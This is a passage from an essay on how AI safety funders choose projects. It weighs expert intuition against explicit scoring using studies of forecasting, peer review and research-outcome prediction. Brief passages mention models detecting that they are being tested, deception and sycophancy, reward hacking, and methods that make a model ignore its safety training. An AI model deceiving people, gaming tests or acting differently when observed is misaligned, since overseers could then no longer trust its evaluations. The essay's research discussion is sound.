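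Karnofsky is especially doubtful. When his interviewer asked whether the odds that a well-defined AI safety project helps were more like 60/40 or 51/49, he said he tended to think "it's worse than 51/49", meaning even closer to a coin toss. Alignment research could draw people to a method that fails and away from one that would have worked, or give them a false sense of security. It could also help a small group control powerful AI and use it to seize power. He said that even annoying the wrong person might do net harm.

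Karnofsky's 51/49 odds were for effects on the whole long-run future, including everyone who will ever live. The interviewer thought the odds were nearer 60/40 over 20 to 50 years, and Karnofsky agreed that such odds are more reasonable for narrower goals. A funder who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe in the next few decades can therefore be more confident than 51/49.

The possibility of harm makes accurate judgement more valuable, if anyone can achieve it. Suppose that 51 of 100 projects would each do one unit of good and the other 49 one unit of harm. Ten picked at random would do 0.2 units of net good on average. A reviewer who can tell good projects from harmful ones 60% of the time would approve about 31 good ones and 20 harmful ones. Ten picked at random from those would do about 2.2 units of net good, eleven times as much. Choosing would matter even if there were capacity for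 every project, because funding all 100 would produce 2 units and funding only the approved ones would produce about 11.

However, 60% may not be achievable. Karnofsky was describing work that he and other careful people had already chosen because they expected it to help. If years of thought got them only to 51/49, another round of review might not improve the odds much.

The interviewer suggested that doubling every kind of safety work at once would surely be more than 51% likely to help. Karnofsky agreed, since a larger sample has less noise. With 1,000 independent projects, each with a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and otherwise doing one unit of harm, the total would be positive about 73% of the time. Spreading effort across many projects makes a good overall result more likely, but it doesn't raise the average value of each project, and it helps less if many of them depend on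 the same mistaken assumption.

Harms may be heavy-tailed too. In *Counterproductive Altruism*, Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that the usual reasons to expect a few interventions to do enormous good are also reasons to expect a few to do enormous harm. The US social policies fit this pattern, with an average benefit-to-cost ratio of −8 among the harmful ones and −140 among the worst 2.5%. In AI safety, a campaign that changes national law could have a huge effect in either direction. Funders who rank projects by the size of their possible effects, without separately asking whether those effects would be good, may put some of the most dangerous projects at the top.

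### What disagreement implies

Thoughtful people have argued for years about what to prioritise and still disagree. In a 2026 draft about choosing what to work on, Brewer sets out the argument that causes therefore probably don't differ wildly in cost-effectiveness, because if one were 100 times better than another, people with similar values should have noticed by now. Brewer also gives the reply that disagreement alone isn't a good enough reason to suspend judgement, and endorses neither view. The first argument applies at least as well to AI safety projects, which people have had less time to compare.

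Judges may disagree about which projects are best because they know too little, not because the projects are equally valuable. If two people can't agree which of two sealed boxes contains the money, it doesn't follow that the boxes contain equal amounts. In the selection model, when two judges each have an accuracy of r and make independent errors, the correlation between their scores is r². At an accuracy of 0.3, the correlation is only 0.09, so the judges would seem to disagree about nearly everything, even if the best project were worth 100 times the median.

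But not knowing which project is better brings their expected values closer together. Suppose one expert thinks project A is worth 100 units and project B is worth 1, and an equally credible expert thinks the reverse. Someone who trusts them equally should expect 50.5 units from either project, even though both experts agree that one is worth 100 times the other. The claim in *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy* is about expected effectiveness, so this kind of disagreement counts against it, at least until someone works out who is right.

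It therefore matters a lot whether people disagree because the projects are equally good or because they don't know which is better. If A and B are equally good, studying them further wastes time, but if one of them is worth 100 units, a study that reliably identified it would be worth almost half the available capacity. In Sempere's experiment, the researchers' estimates mostly agreed after an hour of discussion, which is weak evidence that ignorance plays some part. They may have learned relevant facts from each other, though Sempere points out that social pressure could also have brought their answers together.

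## When expert intuition can be trusted

How much a funder gains from careful selection depends on how accurate its judgement is. The case for intuition has as its second premise that people in the field judge accurately enough without stated criteria. Psychologists have compared professions where expert intuition works with those where it doesn't. The difference seems to lie more in the kind of work than in the experts' confidence or education.

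### Two conditions for skilled intuition

Kahneman and Klein both concluded that skilled intuition has two requirements. The situation has to contain cues that reliably go with particular outcomes, and the expert needs enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. The two researchers had expected to disagree, because Klein had spent much of his career studying successful intuition and Kahneman had spent much of his running experiments in which intuition went wrong.

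Both requirements follow from the idea that intuition is recognition, since people can't recognise a pattern that doesn't exist or that they haven't had a chance to learn. Chess meets both requirements. A master can recognise an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, learned over about a decade of serious play, where mistakes tend to show up quickly. Cues that only make a result more likely can be enough. A good poker player loses many hands but can still learn which bets are favourable.

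Another example is the experienced nurses in one intensive care unit for newborn babies, who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how. But sick babies probably show early signs, and the nurses had seen many sick babies and learned soon afterwards which ones were infected.

Stock picking fails the first condition. If public information reliably showed that a share would rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. Long-range political forecasting seems to fail it too. In Philip Tetlock's long-running study, highly educated experts forecast political events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

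Experts can't judge from their own confidence whether their intuition is reliable. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

Skill at one task also may not carry over to a related one. Auditors can be good at checking accounts and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A 1992 review by James Shanteau found expertise among physicists and mathematicians, but poor performance among personnel selectors and college admissions officers. A senior AI safety researcher who reviews grant applications does both kinds of work, assessing technical arguments and predicting how well applicants will do.

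### Simple rules compared with experts

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. Most of the experts were clinical psychologists, and the predicted outcomes included academic success and violence. According to Kahneman and Klein, the formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though the experts had more information.

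Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, went further and argued that the formula doesn't need carefully chosen weights. It can put the variables on a common scale and add them up. One of his example applicants to graduate school has an admissions test score of 750 and an average grade of 3.3, and another has 680 and 3.7. Suppose, with invented figures, that applicants average 650 on the test with a standard deviation of 75, and 3.5 on grades with a standard deviation of 0.25. The first applicant is 1.33 standard deviations above average on the test and 0.8 below on grades, for a total of 0.53. The second ranks higher, at 0.4 above on the test and 0.8 above on grades, for a total of 1.2.

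Dawes compared this method with human judges and with two other ways of setting the weights. The table gives the correlation between each set of predictions and the outcomes. The random weights were random only in size, so each variable still counted in the direction the researchers expected. The fitted weights came from one set of cases and were tested on another.

| Outcome predicted | Average judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
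|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades at Illinois, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The last row is the most striking result but also the weakest evidence. The judges were the university's own admissions committee, but Dawes calculated the committee's correlation of 0.19 from only 23 students, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6. All 23 had been admitted, and leaving out the applicants rated lowest tends to make a committee look less accurate than it was. The comparisons for first-year grades used 90 students and 121 judges, and equal weights still did far better than the average judge.

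In those comparisons, the judges' accuracy was a little over 0.3, while equal weights reached 0.6. In the selection model, an increase of that size could nearly double the gain over random choice. A scoring rule that improved the choice of AI safety projects as much as it improved predictions of students' grades would be very valuable, but grades are much easier to predict from an application than the effects of research are.

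Simple rules do well partly because they always give the same answer for the same case, while people often reach different conclusions on different occasions. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed how much this matters by building a statistical model of each of 29 clinicians' diagnoses. For 26 of them, the model was more accurate than the clinician.

Dawes also thought experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors recorded features of each biopsy and then rated how severe the disease was overall. The overall ratings were almost useless for predicting how long the patients would live, but the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival when a statistical model combined them.

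Most of these examples concern students and patients, but one concerns organisations. Forty-three bank loan officers tried to predict which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, using five financial ratios they had asked for. On average, they classified 74% of the firms correctly. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly, and only nine officers did better. Dawes may have chosen that ratio after seeing how well it did, which would exaggerate its advantage.

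The largest comparison of experts with formulas is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. It found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. By Kahneman and Klein's count, the formula was better in 63 studies, the experts were better in eight, and the two did about equally well in 65. Experts therefore matched or beat the formula in just over half the studies, which is a better record than summaries of this research often suggest. However, a formula that only equals an expert is usually cheaper to use.

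Replacing one expert with a committee doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, count discussion with colleagues as part of the informal method. A grant panel that discusses each proposal and then votes on its overall impression would be using that method, which usually did worse than the formal method or only matched it.

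### Why the results may not carry over

In all these studies, the researchers could look up the outcome, such as who got good grades or which firms went bankrupt, and count how often each method had been right. AI safety has no record of how much past projects reduced the risk of catastrophe.

Without known outcomes, nobody can calculate good weights for a formula. Dawes reports that fitted weights need about 15 to 20 cases per variable before they predict better than equal weights. For the five criteria in AISI's Alignment Project, that would mean 75 to 100 finished projects of known value. AISI funded 60, and even when those are finished, nobody will know how much each one reduced the risk.

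Equal weights avoid this difficulty, and Dawes recommended them when nobody can measure the outcome. They still require someone to know whether each criterion makes a project better or worse. A higher test score is almost certainly not a sign of a worse student. In AI safety, a more capable team will probably have a larger effect, but a larger effect is worse if the team's work mainly helps companies build dangerous systems sooner. Adding points for capability would then move the project up the list when it should move down.

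Some people thought that judges might do better at predicting long-term outcomes. Dawes replied that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict, so judges would catch up with formulas only if the formulas' predictions got worse faster than theirs, and nobody had given a reason to expect that. His reply is fair for students' careers but less convincing for AI safety, where the meaning of a criterion may change as the technology does. Kahneman and Klein accept that a formula needs a set of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to make it obsolete. A researcher's intuition can also go out of date if it comes from experience with older models.

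### What AI safety researchers can learn from experience

Some judgements in AI safety meet both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions fairly well. A researcher who often runs experiments on language models finds out within days or weeks whether the code works, whether the model does the task at all and whether the result is clear enough to interpret. After a few hundred attempts, the researcher's sense that an experiment won't work is probably worth taking seriously.

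Researchers get much less practice at choosing problems. *Research Taste Exercises*, a set of rough notes on learning to pick good problems, points out that testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year. At four a year, that is 40 in a decade. Nanda (2025) argues in *My Research Process* that people can nevertheless learn research taste through practice, feedback and mentoring, and that beginners should start with the parts that give faster feedback.

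Mentoring can speed up learning a lot, because a student can compare opinions with a mentor many times a week. But the student learns to agree with the mentor, which is useful if the mentor has seen many projects succeed and fail. A mentor who has never found out which projects made AI safer can't pass that knowledge on. Reputation has the same weakness. Researchers who study expert intuition often identify experts by asking their colleagues, but Kahneman and Klein add that there must be evidence that their opinion reflects real success.

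Experts may never get feedback on how a project affects catastrophic risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10% and a very good project lowers it to 9.9%. If no catastrophe happens, that is little evidence that the project helped, because it was by far the most likely result anyway. To clearly distinguish the project's effect from chance, an observer would need to watch about 700,000 worlds with the project and as many without it. We can observe only one world, and hundreds of projects are affecting it at once.

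The lack of feedback allows hidden failure, in which a project seems to succeed but does no good. *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk* says a project needs both adoption (people use or build on it) and effectiveness (this use reduces risk). A project can fall short because it tackles the wrong problem, has the wrong solution or carries out a good plan badly. A lack of adoption is fairly easy to see, but a lack of effectiveness is much harder to detect. One of the essay's examples is technically new research into the inner workings of AI models that doesn't help.

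People who run projects can therefore develop good intuition about adoption. An organiser can learn which events students attend, and a researcher can learn which papers other researchers cite. But this experience doesn't show them whether the students or the papers end up reducing risk. In business, as a reader of the essay pointed out, people who are bad at making money soon go out of business, but an AI safety organisation can keep its funding even if it is bad at reducing risk.

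Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein give the example of an early 20th-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would soon develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and confirmed his hunches. Dawes describes a milder version in which an admissions officer takes a student's success as proof of good selection, even though the teaching was largely responsible.

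Grantmakers can easily make the same mistake. A grant pays for two researchers for a year, they publish four papers, and the grantmaker concludes that the team was a good choice. But many of the rejected teams might also have published four papers with the same money. After ten such grants, the grantmaker will be more confident but may be no better at choosing teams.

Good technical judgement may add to the overconfidence. Kahneman and Klein note that a financial analyst may be able to tell whether a firm will do well but not whether its shares are too cheap, because the price already reflects what other buyers know. Similarly, a researcher may correctly predict that a study of deceptive models will succeed but have no special insight into whether a sixth team should work on deception. The value of adding a team depends on what the other five are doing, and running good experiments gives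 researchers little practice in judging that value.

The gap between the two kinds of judgement is narrower for some projects than for others. A team working on reward hacking can measure whether today's models cheat less, and a company can report whether it has adopted the team's method, so researchers' intuition about those steps could become quite good. They would still be guessing whether less cheating in current models means a lower risk from much more capable ones.

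### Knowledge that experts can't put into words

The best argument for trusting intuition anyway is that experts may know things that nobody has yet written down. When researchers questioned the nurses closely about particular babies, the nurses identified a range of cues, some of which hadn't appeared in the nursing or medical literature. If a hospital had replaced their judgement with a checklist based on published research, it would have lost those cues. A few cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a checklist based on adult patients would have counted them as evidence against infection.

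An AI safety funder could make the same mistake if its scoring form asks only about feasibility, novelty and the quality of the team. A proposed test for deception might score well on all three but make an experienced researcher uneasy. It may remind the researcher of similar tests they worked on, which failed because the models detected that they were being tested. Since the form doesn't ask about this, the researcher's knowledge won't affect the decision.

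Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *In favour of exploring nagging doubts about x-risk*, defends paying attention to such doubts. (X-risk, or existential risk, is the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.) He had been talking to a respected professional in the field who accepted the arguments for the work but didn't feel at gut level that it was important. Cotton-Barratt thinks people who override their gut with arguments often lose track of what matters most in their day-to-day choices. He also thinks people in this field are unusually likely to forget that they can know something relevant before they can state it. Colleagues who encourage each other to take explicit arguments seriously may end up discouraging attention to anything else.

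But he wants people to name the doubts, discuss them and write about them, and doesn't suggest acting on them as they stand. Others will benefit from hearing a doubt that is right, and discussing one that is wrong may help people who share it. He adds that in this field people should be "unusually unwilling to trust our gut takes without hearing the arguments". His essay therefore supports using intuition to improve explicit reasoning, but gives little support to replacing it.

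Seth Herd, a commenter who works on existential risk full time, agreed that intuition and analysis work best together but was sceptical that analysis could ever settle the doubts, because the situation is too complex. He contrasted the field with plumbing, where people can rely on techniques and ways of running a business that earlier generations have already tried out. People in AI safety have no long tradition to make up for their own lack of feedback, so they mostly have to work out for themselves what is worth doing.

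It is also hard to tell when a feeling reflects real knowledge. The nurses' hunches could be checked against blood tests. Kahneman's feeling about the officer candidates was strong too, and only the training school's results showed that it was almost worthless. The experts in Meehl's review had information that the formulas lacked, but it usually didn't help them. Intuition can also respond to irrelevant features. Baseball scouts, for example, had plenty of experience but were too easily swayed by a player's looks.

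Putting a hunch into words lets others check at least part of it. If the uneasy researcher says that models noticed earlier tests, a colleague can look up those tests and see whether the new one has the same flaw. Similarly, once the nurses had described the cues, researchers confirmed them with nurses at another hospital and created a programme to teach them to new staff.

### Explicit estimates need feedback too

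Explicit estimates still rely on intuition when outcomes are missing. Suppose a funder multiplies the size of a risk by the chance that a method works and the chance that AI companies adopt it. The funder can ask companies about adoption, but the other two numbers will mostly come from somebody's intuition. If a reviewer puts the chance of the method working at 10% and it is really 1%, the final estimate will be ten times too high. The early estimate for bednets was also far too high, and evaluators in global health had enough evidence to revise it, but an equally large error about an AI safety project might never be discovered.

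Kahneman and Klein think a formula can beat experts when the cues are weak, because it uses them consistently. But if no available cue predicts the outcome, the formula will do no better than chance. A formula that imitates an experienced grantmaker would remove the day-to-day variation in their judgements, but it would repeat any mistaken belief they have about what reduces risk.

Even so, an explicit method can help people separate questions they would otherwise mix up. In 1974, Denver's police wanted to switch to a new type of bullet, and opponents objected that it caused worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts and argued about particular bullets. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve and the ballistics experts to rate each bullet against those aims. Giving these aims equal weight, they found a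 bullet that stopped attackers more effectively than the existing one and was less likely to cause serious injury, and the city adopted it.

This worked without anyone having to predict a distant outcome, but the experts did have good evidence about how bullets behave. The choice of weights also mattered less than it might seem, because all but eight bullets were clearly worse than some other bullet. An AI safety panel could separate its questions in the same way, and could probably judge a project's cost, or how many teams already work on a problem, fairly well. Its ratings of a project's eventual effect on risk would be far less reliable.

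*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* argues that deliberate thinking about impact matters more when people have no proven approach to copy. That shows why better thinking would be useful, but not that it will succeed. The essay reports that Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2025 because he had doubts similar to Karnofsky's about whether such work does more good than harm. Clifton had presumably thought about the question a great deal.

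The essay's other argument is more persuasive. Experts can often give specific reasons why a project is unlikely to help, and reviewers can check those reasons long before anyone knows the outcome. For example, if an outside team's plan works only if an AI company changes how it trains its main product, a reviewer can ask whether any company has agreed to do so. Such objections can rule out a weak project or lead the team to fix it, but they are much less useful for deciding which of two sound projects would reduce risk more.

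## How well researchers predict which research will succeed

Nurses and loan officers do different work from AI safety researchers, so their record is only indirect evidence about how well researchers choose projects. More direct evidence comes from experiments in which experts judged research ideas that were then tested, and from studies of grant and paper review.

### How alignment researchers say they choose

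In *How I select alignment research projects*, an interview from April 2024, Ethan Perez of Anthropic described two ways of finding a project. Working top-down, he starts from a problem, such as models being too easy to trick into misbehaving, and looks for an approach. Working bottom-up, he notices something interesting, tries it, and works out later what problem it might help with. For example, he once wondered whether models know when someone is testing them, so he tried some questions on them. He knew other people thought the topic was important, but he "just hadn't explicitly ranked it".

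Starting a bottom-up project is therefore mostly a matter of intuition, but Perez sets out his reasons before he commits much time. After about a day of experiments, he writes up the results and the motivation and asks colleagues for comments before deciding whether to continue. He also often writes a two-page plan and sends it to people whose views he respects. The most useful comment at that stage is often that the project wouldn't matter much even if it succeeded. He sees it as a warning sign if an experiment takes more than a day to run or the first one needs a month of preparation, though he would make an exception for a very good idea. When a project is going slowly, he compares it with the best alternative, because almost any project looks useful on its own.

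The post *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* lists questions that Dane Sherburn, a former MATS scholar, uses to prioritise. Six are practical, such as whether a mentor could help, how soon the first results would arrive and how easy it would be to leave. Two are about whether the research question is clear and whether the results could change his mind, and one is about how exciting he finds the project. Only two directly concern risk: whether he can tell himself "a believable story" in which the project reduces the risk from AI, and whether the project could increase that risk by making AI more capable.

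Ideally, he would estimate how many "microdooms" (one-in-a-million chances of catastrophe) the project averts. But the list has no weights and no rule for combining the answers. Although the criteria are explicit, the judgement about risk and the final choice still rest largely on intuition.

A reader of Perez's interview objected that the bottom-up method was "a recipe for very mediocre projects", which would lead to publications but little that others wouldn't have done anyway. Perez replied that the method suits people who think some promising lines of work have too few researchers doing them well. He added that anyone who disliked his research should ignore his advice. They disagree about the marginal value of such projects, which a day of experiments can't settle.

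### Guessing which idea will work

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested a narrower skill in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They showed experts in language processing pairs of ideas from published papers, such as two methods of getting a model to ignore its safety training, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks (standard tests). Twenty-five experts judged 45 pairs. Five experts judged each pair, spending about nine minutes per judgement. The majority was right on 48.9% of the pairs, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Counting only the best expert on each topic raised accuracy to 60%, but Wen and colleagues chose those experts by their scores on the same pairs, so some of them were probably just lucky.

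With only 45 pairs, the majority's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. The pairs were also hard. A language model that Wen and colleagues had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs was right 77% of the time on the full test set but only 64% on these. Both ideas in a pair came from the same paper, so somebody had already thought each of them worth testing, and the experts never had to tell a promising idea from a hopeless one.

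Individual experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards it. The experts probably shared some errors, since they were often misled by ideas that had complicated mathematics but didn't work.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) compared ratings of research ideas before and after people carried them out. They randomly assigned 19 ideas written by experts and 24 written by a language model to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each. Reviewers had scored all the ideas from 1 to 10 beforehand, and 58 reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows the correlation between the scores before and after.

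| Score | Experts' ideas | Language model's ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 0.21 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 0.16 | −0.09 |

These correlations are close to what random scores would produce, but the samples are small. For the experts' ideas, the true correlation between overall scores could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. The later scores were also noisy and depended partly on the skill of whoever did the work. Both problems would weaken the correlation even if the first reviewers had judged the ideas well.

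The average scores are clearer evidence of a mistake. As original ideas, the language model's proposals had an overall score of 5.4 and the experts' had 4.6. As finished projects, they scored 3.4 and 4.0. The final difference could be chance, but the language model's scores clearly fell more. Reviewers of the original ideas had often assumed that a method would work, while reviewers of the finished projects could see the results and the missing comparisons.

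Six of the language model's ideas also relied on people to rate the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. One reviewer had been excited by the human ratings in one proposal. Asking how much time and money such ratings would take might have exposed the problem in advance, although the language model's ideas still fell more in score than the human ideas when those six were excluded.

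### Tests on AI safety research

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score 135 research proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each proposal. When they worked alone, they agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, about as often as they would by chance.

The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement with people outside the pair rose to 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence. Discussion alone doesn't explain this, because agreement across all 353 comparisons was 49%. Only 65 of them involved strong confidence, so the researchers agreed fairly well on a small part of the work and hardly at all on the rest.

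How often judges agree doesn't show how accurate they are. Two judges who are each right 62% of the time and make independent mistakes will agree on only 53% of pairs (0.62² + 0.38²), so the researchers may have had some skill when they worked alone. But judges who all overrate the same fashionable topic will agree often and still be wrong. Nobody carried out the proposals, so Baig and colleagues couldn't tell how often the researchers were right.

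*TASTE* examined why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of 129 disagreements, the main reason was different expectations about things like how well a technique would work or how future AI systems would behave. Another 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently, and in 17% someone had misread the proposal. The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and one reader of the paper objected that such an exercise gave judges too little to form a considered opinion. More time would probably prevent most of the misreadings, but the researchers still wouldn't know how future AI systems will behave.

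In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested ideas from 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years in the field. They asked the researchers to propose ways of training a small model out of a fault such as deception or telling users what they want to hear. Each researcher had up to eight hours and couldn't revise the idea after seeing results. The 30 ideas covered seven faults, and for three of these, no idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities.

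This was a strict test, because an idea scored zero unless it improved every one of three to five benchmarks. Still, the researchers had presumably proposed ideas they expected to work. AI agents that could keep revising their methods beat the best human idea for all seven faults, after about six hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. Chen and colleagues don't consider the comparison fair, because only the agents could learn from failed attempts. But the result does support Perez's habit of running a quick experiment before deciding whether to commit, at least for problems where an experiment takes 30 minutes and a benchmark can score it.

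### Taste when feedback is quick

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) later tested one part of research taste, the ability to choose experiments once someone else has set the problem. In *TasteVal*, 24 experts directed experiments on eight AI development tasks while an AI agent wrote the code. Each expert could use up to 40 hours of computing on one processor. The best AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the results of the best expert attempt with less than half the computing time, at about a thirtieth of the average expert's cost. The uncertainty is large, but the model was probably at least slightly more efficient than the best expert. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, so we can't infer from this test whether experts or AI models would be better at choosing the problem.

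AI models can also predict some experimental results. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked models to predict the effects of 269 changes to machine-learning programs. The best model's predictions correlated at 0.7 with the actual effects. Under simple statistical assumptions, always choosing the change this model ranked highest would capture about 70% of the improvement that the best change offers over the average one.

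Judging whether an experiment is worth doing seems harder. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had AI agents propose five experiments based on a recent paper and rank them. The experiments they ranked highest were better than random, but Kanke found no evidence that they were better than the ones the agents had written down first. Other AI models judged the value of the experiments, so this result also depends on those models' taste.

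Records of past results seem to improve predictions. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), giving models information from earlier experiments raised the rank correlation between their predictions and the results of new experiments in the same setting by 0.27. If people benefit in a similar way, a funder that keeps good records of failed projects could gradually get better at predicting the outcomes it can observe.

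### Grant and paper review

Reviewers of grants and papers have more time than the people in most of these experiments, but they also disagree a lot. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier et al., 2018), 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. On average, two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for two different applications.

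NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent some of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2014 the committees agreed on whether to accept 74% of 166 papers, and in 2021 they agreed on about three quarters of 882 papers. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so the real committees did somewhat better than chance. In both years, about half of the accepted papers would have been different if the conference had repeated the review.

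Reviewers could agree with each other and still be wrong, so researchers have also tested whether review scores predict later success. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, studied more than 130,000 grants funded by the NIH. Grants with review scores one standard deviation worse led to 15% fewer citations, even after Li and Agha controlled for the applicant's past record. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 of these grants with scores in the best 20%. Within this group, they found that scores poorly predicted which grants would be more productive.

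These findings are compatible because, with 100,000 grants, researchers can detect a relationship much too weak to help a funder choose between two applications.

### Why scores predict less among the winners

Both analyses covered only funded grants, and all 25 applications in the study by Pier and colleagues were eventually funded. This creates a problem called range restriction. Applications that have all passed a selection have similar scores, so random errors account for more of the differences between them.

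Suppose a funder scores proposals with an accuracy of 0.6 and funds the top 10%. If scores and the logarithms of project values follow bell curves, the correlation among the funded projects is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the correlation among all applicants and u is the spread of scores among funded projects, as a fraction of the spread among all applicants. For the top 10%, u is about 0.41, so r′ is only about 0.3. If the funder's true accuracy were 0.3, the correlation among funded projects would be about 0.13.

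In the earlier selection model, when project values were widely spread, a review with an accuracy of 0.6 made funded projects 4.3 times as valuable on average as projects picked at random. A funder who looked back at only the funded projects could easily miss this benefit and conclude that the review had been a waste of time. To measure the benefit, the funder would need to find out what the rejected projects would have achieved, for example by funding a random sample of them.

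Range restriction doesn't explain every poor result. Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random, rather than selecting those with the highest scores, and still found almost no correlation. Weak prediction also matters in practice whatever its cause, because a funder as selective as AISI's Alignment Project probably has to choose among several good proposals, where scores help least.

### Citations and benchmarks as substitutes for reduced risk

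Even perfect predictions of citations would leave out much of what an AI safety funder wants to know. Researchers cite papers that help their own work, which may include making AI more capable. A paper in a crowded area can attract hundreds of citations even if another team would have published the same result a month later, so citations are a poor guide to its marginal value. A system for sharing incident reports might prevent serious accidents even if no one cites it.

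Benchmark results are closer to the goal for some technical projects, but they can mislead. Chen and colleagues found that when their agents tried to improve scores on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. They therefore had the agents work on several benchmarks and checked the results on another that the agents never saw. This makes it more likely that a method really changes a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the method would work on a far more capable AI system or that any company would use it.

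If experts can't reliably predict benchmark results, they probably can't predict reductions in catastrophic risk either, because a technical project usually has to work before it can reduce risk. However, someone who is bad at guessing which of two methods will score higher might still be good at spotting that neither addresses an important problem. None of these experiments tested that skill, which Perez relies on when he asks colleagues whether a project would matter if it succeeded.

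### Rejecting weak projects and ordering good ones

Reviewers seem to be better at recognising weak work than at ranking strong work. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence, who had organised the first NeurIPS experiment, followed up its papers seven years later. Review scores did not correlate with citations among accepted papers, but higher scores were associated with more citations among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the review process was good at identifying poor papers but not good ones.

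AI safety researchers also seem able to agree about large differences in quality. In the study by Baig and colleagues, when a confident researcher scored two proposals for the same research question at least two points apart on a five-point scale, others preferred the same one 83% of the time, though this covers fewer than 20 pairs. An AI safety panel can probably remove clearly weak proposals, but it should treat the exact order of the rest as very uncertain. That uncertainty is the usual argument for choosing among them by lottery.

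Experts can sometimes tell which of their own predictions to trust. In *SciPredict* (2026), scientists predicted the results of experiments in their own fields and were right about 20% of the time. But they were right about 80% of the time on questions they considered predictable, and 5% of the time on questions they thought only an experiment could answer. Confidence isn't always informative, as Kahneman found when he assessed officer candidates. It is probably more useful when the answer follows from established principles, which is true of few questions about the long-term effects of AI safety projects.

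### Whether several judges help

In theory, averaging several judges' scores can help a lot, because their errors partly cancel out. If each judge has an accuracy of r and any two judges' scores have a correlation of ρ, the average of k judges has an accuracy of r√(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)). If each judge's accuracy is 0.3 and their errors are independent, ρ is 0.09, and averaging five judges raises accuracy to about 0.58. If the judges share many mistakes and ρ is 0.5, accuracy rises only to about 0.39.

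The experiments give little sign of such gains. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the majority vote of five experts did no better than chance. When Baig and colleagues averaged a confident researcher's original scores with a discussion partner's, agreement with other researchers was 57%, compared with 59% without averaging. Both samples were small, and the second result measures agreement, not accuracy. Still, averaging can't create accuracy if individual judges have none. A second reader will often catch a misreading, but if most judges share a wrong idea about future AI systems, their average will be wrong even though they agree.

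### What poor review implies for explicit scoring

These poor results are evidence against explicit scoring as well as intuition, at least when reviewers fill in the form by intuition. NIH reviewers score applications against stated criteria. The reviewers recruited by Si and colleagues gave separate scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness on a form, and those who judged the finished projects had to give two or three sentences of reasons for each score. The researchers in the study by Baig and colleagues also had a written rubric. None of these studies had the same people judge the same projects with and without a form, so they can't show whether the forms made the judgements better or worse.

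An explicit process can fix some errors more easily than others. A panel that agreed in advance how much importance, tractability and novelty should count could avoid many of the disagreements that came from weighing them differently. But agreed weights wouldn't help reviewers predict whether a technique will still work on much more capable models.

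## Choosing by personal fit, and the spread of effort that results

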